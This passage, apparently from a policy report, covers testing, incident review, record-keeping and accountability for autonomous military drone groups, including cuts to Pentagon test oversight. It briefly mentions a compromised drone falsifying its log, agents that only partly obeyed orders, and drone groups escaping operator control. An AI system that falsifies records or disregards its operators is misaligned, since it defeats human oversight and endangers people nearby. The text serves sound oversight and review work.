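A simulator can run all 15,184 combinations many times, including ones that would be dangerous to fly. It is good at finding mistakes in rules and software. In the work by Borghoff and colleagues, a collision between two simulated drones exposed a software error without damaging anything.

A simulator contains only the faults and conditions that someone has put in. A simulation of the Melbourne drone show with mild wind and a script in place of the pilot would not have revealed the drones' weak motors or the pilot's failure to notice the wind reading. Flights are also needed to find out how radio signals behave in real terrain, how batteries age and how long a distracted person takes to react.

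Testers can use real flights to judge how far to trust the simulator. They might choose 30 combinations at random, write down what the simulator predicts for each, and then fly them. Even if all 30 predictions are right, the simulator could still be wrong in almost 10% of cases, because a simulator with a 9.5% error rate would have about a 5% chance of getting all 30 right (0.905³⁰ ≈ 0.05). A million simulated missions with hardly any failures therefore can't establish that real drones would fail as rarely, though they can help testers choose the combinations most worth flying.

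### Operational testing in the United States

*Operational testing* means trying out a weapon under realistic conditions with typical users. An independent Pentagon office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), oversees it for major weapons. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to drop any functions that were redundant or not required by law, and to cut its civilian staff. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by the congressional watchdog GAO, concludes that the changes streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee the 173 programmes on its list, down from 265 a year earlier.

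GAO's breakdown of the office's authorised civilian positions adds up to 89 in May 2025, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. In a letter to Hegseth published in August, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross cite the same GAO report for a fall from 126 to 30 (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). GAO's breakdown may omit some posts. The fall to 30 was a loss of about two-thirds of the office's civilian positions by the breakdown's count, or about three-quarters by the letter's.

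Staff who assess individual programmes told GAO that they now had more programmes to cover, or had some in fields they did not know. They said this raised the risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. According to the letter, Hegseth predicted in his order that it would save more than $300 million a year, and DOT&E maintains in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) that it continued to provide rigorous and independent evaluations. GAO's account deserves more weight on the office's capacity because it draws on staffing records as well as interviews, but it doesn't identify any weapon that went into service with a defect because of the cuts.

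The office also covers few of the programmes that use the middle tier of acquisition, a faster route for developing weapons. It received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand that coverage, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). In February 2026, only 15 of about 110 such programmes were on its list. Staff told GAO they worried that the armed services could use the faster route to avoid some tests.

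Outsiders also have less information. The office has removed its public annual reports from its website, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026). The Pentagon called this "a proactive measure designed to strengthen U.S. operational security posture". But POGO, a watchdog group, found that only the links had been removed and the files were still on the site on 17 August, so the step did little for security at that point. Such reports are one of the few places where the public could learn whether a drone group had passed a test of collective control.

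Congress may reverse part of this through a bill that is not yet law. The 8 December text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has a section on the test office's deputy directors and the availability of its annual reports. Other sections cover a repository for test data, test corridors for small drones and autonomy requirements for uncrewed surface vessels.

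Last year's defence act requires a separate Pentagon framework for assessing AI models. The framework is due in June 2027 and the first assessments by January 2028, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). Assessments are mandatory only for systems with at least 500 users a year in the department. Software for commanding armed drones could be exempt if only a few hundred people use it, although the number of users has little to do with the harm it could cause.

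### What to record

An incident review depends on records that somebody decided to keep before launch. For the twelve drones, the most useful are:

- every order, with the time, the person who gave it, the console it came from and the drones that confirmed it
- each drone's reported position and an independent track of where it was
- what the operator's screen showed, including alarms and who or what closed them
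- the versions of the software, map, rules and member list on each drone
- the source of any information on which a drone based a decision
- each permission renewal, restriction, isolation and use of an irreversibility budget.

Status logs take little storage. A 200-byte record from each drone every second totals about 17 megabytes over a two-hour mission, though video needs far more. The drones' clocks also have to agree. If they differ by five seconds, reviewers can't tell which of two failures three seconds apart came first, and may mistake a shared cause for a cascade.

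Drones should send copies of the essential records to the ground while they can, because a hostile drone may falsify its log, and losing a drone means losing the log stored on it. In Melbourne, divers recovered only slightly more than half of the sunken drones.

The Senate bill would require records of target selection, the system's decision logic and the operator's actions in enough detail for a later review. These records would help most with weapons, but reviewers should also have them when a group of unarmed systems leaves its operator's control.

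### Questions for a review, in order

Sahoo proposes that a review should first establish the facts, then the causes, then who was responsible, and finally what to change. For a drone group, that order leads to questions like these:

1. What did each drone do, and when?
2. Which orders reached it, and did it carry them out?
3. Did the drones fail together or one after another?
4. When did the first sign of trouble appear, and when did the operator notice it?
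5. Which limits held, and which did not?
6. Was the cause an adversary, a design fault, a human error, the surroundings or a mixture?
7. Who could have prevented it with the information they had?
8. What has to change, and which new test would show that the change works?

A review that starts by assigning blame would give witnesses a reason to withhold information and might lead investigators to settle on a cause too early. After the second Patriot shootdown, for instance, it was more useful to ask why the officer's order caused a launch than whether to reprimand the officer.

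Sahoo's framework requires a review when the overall control score falls below 0.6. If the other measures stay high, a group of twelve drones could have four severed without triggering a review, since eight out of twelve is 0.67. A missed deadline, a breached limit, a false isolation or any severed armed drone would be a better trigger. Near misses should also trigger a review, because they are more common than accidents and reviewers can learn much the same lessons from them.

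The invented eight-drone mission ends with such a review, which recommends a stricter pass mark for the type of agent that only partly obeyed. But that agent's score of 0.4 was already below the existing pass mark of 0.6. If it had passed its original test, the more likely problem was that the test lacked convincing false data. The review also recommends that future tests assume adversaries are better at faking sensor data, which addresses this problem directly.

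### Who is responsible

Sahoo divides the work among several institutions. The table adapts that division to a drone group.

| Who | Before the mission | After an incident |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Builds in logs, and restrictions that the planning software can't override | Helps to trace the fault and corrects it |
| Buyer | Tests the whole group with some drones compromised, and rejects it if it fails | Adds the incident to future tests |
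| Commander | Sets limits and budgets, and launches only under conditions the tests covered | Preserves the records and starts the review |
| Regulator | Sets the standard for group tests | Runs or oversees the review and enforces its findings |

Suppose the twelve drones miss the four-minute deadline because the software keeps auctioning the northern sector. The developer is responsible for the fault. If the buyer tested the drones only individually, it is responsible for accepting the group. A commander who knew about the problem and launched anyway shares the responsibility, but an operator who promptly sent the right order does not.

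A Pentagon official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* said that responsibility for lawful use rests with "the human operator and the chain of command", not with the software. The official is right that software can't be held responsible, but the statement omits the people who designed, tested and bought it. An operator can't be expected to compensate for a fault that those people failed to find.

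The Senate bill would make a designated commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements, however much AI contributed, which would prevent people from shifting blame to one another. However, the bill defines that commander as the highest-ranking officer with operational or administrative command over the weapon, who may be far removed from the mission. The bill would also restore the 2012 rule against weapons choosing new targets after losing contact, and extend it to fully autonomous weapons.

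The American military has no outside regulator for such systems, so the Pentagon is largely responsible for the work in the last row of the table. Its office for the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten positions by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*).

### Scrutiny from outside

Congress can ask questions that the Pentagon might not. It already requires the Pentagon to notify it within 30 days of any waiver of the directive on autonomous weapons, with an unclassified explanation, as Basumallik and colleagues describe. The Pentagon must also brief Congress after any change to the directive and report yearly on approvals and deployments until the end of 2029. These rules don't cover groups of unarmed drones.

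Senator Ruben Gallego's letter of June 2026 is a good example of more pointed scrutiny. Gallego asked Hegseth to answer six questions within two weeks. Besides the one about friendly fire, they were:

- Has the Pentagon assessed whether adversaries want to use incidents with autonomous weapons to cost the United States its access to allied bases and airspace?
- How is it balancing speed against the risk that adversaries manipulate the weapons?
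- What protects civilians in host countries?
- Have allies received briefings about autonomous weapons in or crossing their territory, and how often?
- Who is responsible for reducing civilian harm, and does the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group have its own staff for it?

None of the six questions requires a test result, so the Pentagon could answer them all by describing policies. A seventh question might be how long an operator took to regain control when testers compromised a quarter of the group, and how many trials the testers ran.

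### When another state sees an attack

A malfunction near a border can become an international incident. If counterfeit navigation signals lead three of the twelve drones into a neighbouring country, its radar operators see military drones crossing the border together. They can't tell from the radar whether the drones are lost, spying or guiding an attack. The neighbour may shoot them down, which does little harm, or strike the place they came from.

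Sahoo proposes an international incident-reporting system, modelled on the one used in aviation, so that states are less likely to interpret a loss of control as deliberate escalation. International bodies would also receive anonymised findings from reviews. Over time, states could learn from these reports that malfunctions are common and what they look like. But the reports would arrive too late to help during an incident, when a neighbouring state may have only minutes to decide how to respond.

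To warn a neighbouring state about stray drones, a state needs a direct line to it and a message format both have agreed on. The message could give the number of drones, whether they are armed, their last confirmed position, what they will do without contact and when their batteries will run out. The neighbour has reason to doubt the warning, since an attacker could claim a malfunction as cover. The sender can make it more credible by pulling the rest of the group back from the border and accepting in advance that the neighbour may shoot down the stray drones.

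Notification may confirm to an adversary that its jamming worked, and it reveals how the drones behave when they lose contact. Between states at war, these military disadvantages will usually be too great to justify it. In peacetime, and especially for unarmed drones, they are small compared with the risk of a mistaken strike.

The commander also needs authority to send the message without waiting for approval from the capital. A drone flying at 15 metres per second can reach a border 9 km away in ten minutes. If approval takes half an hour, the drone could be 18 km inside the other country before anyone there receives an explanation.
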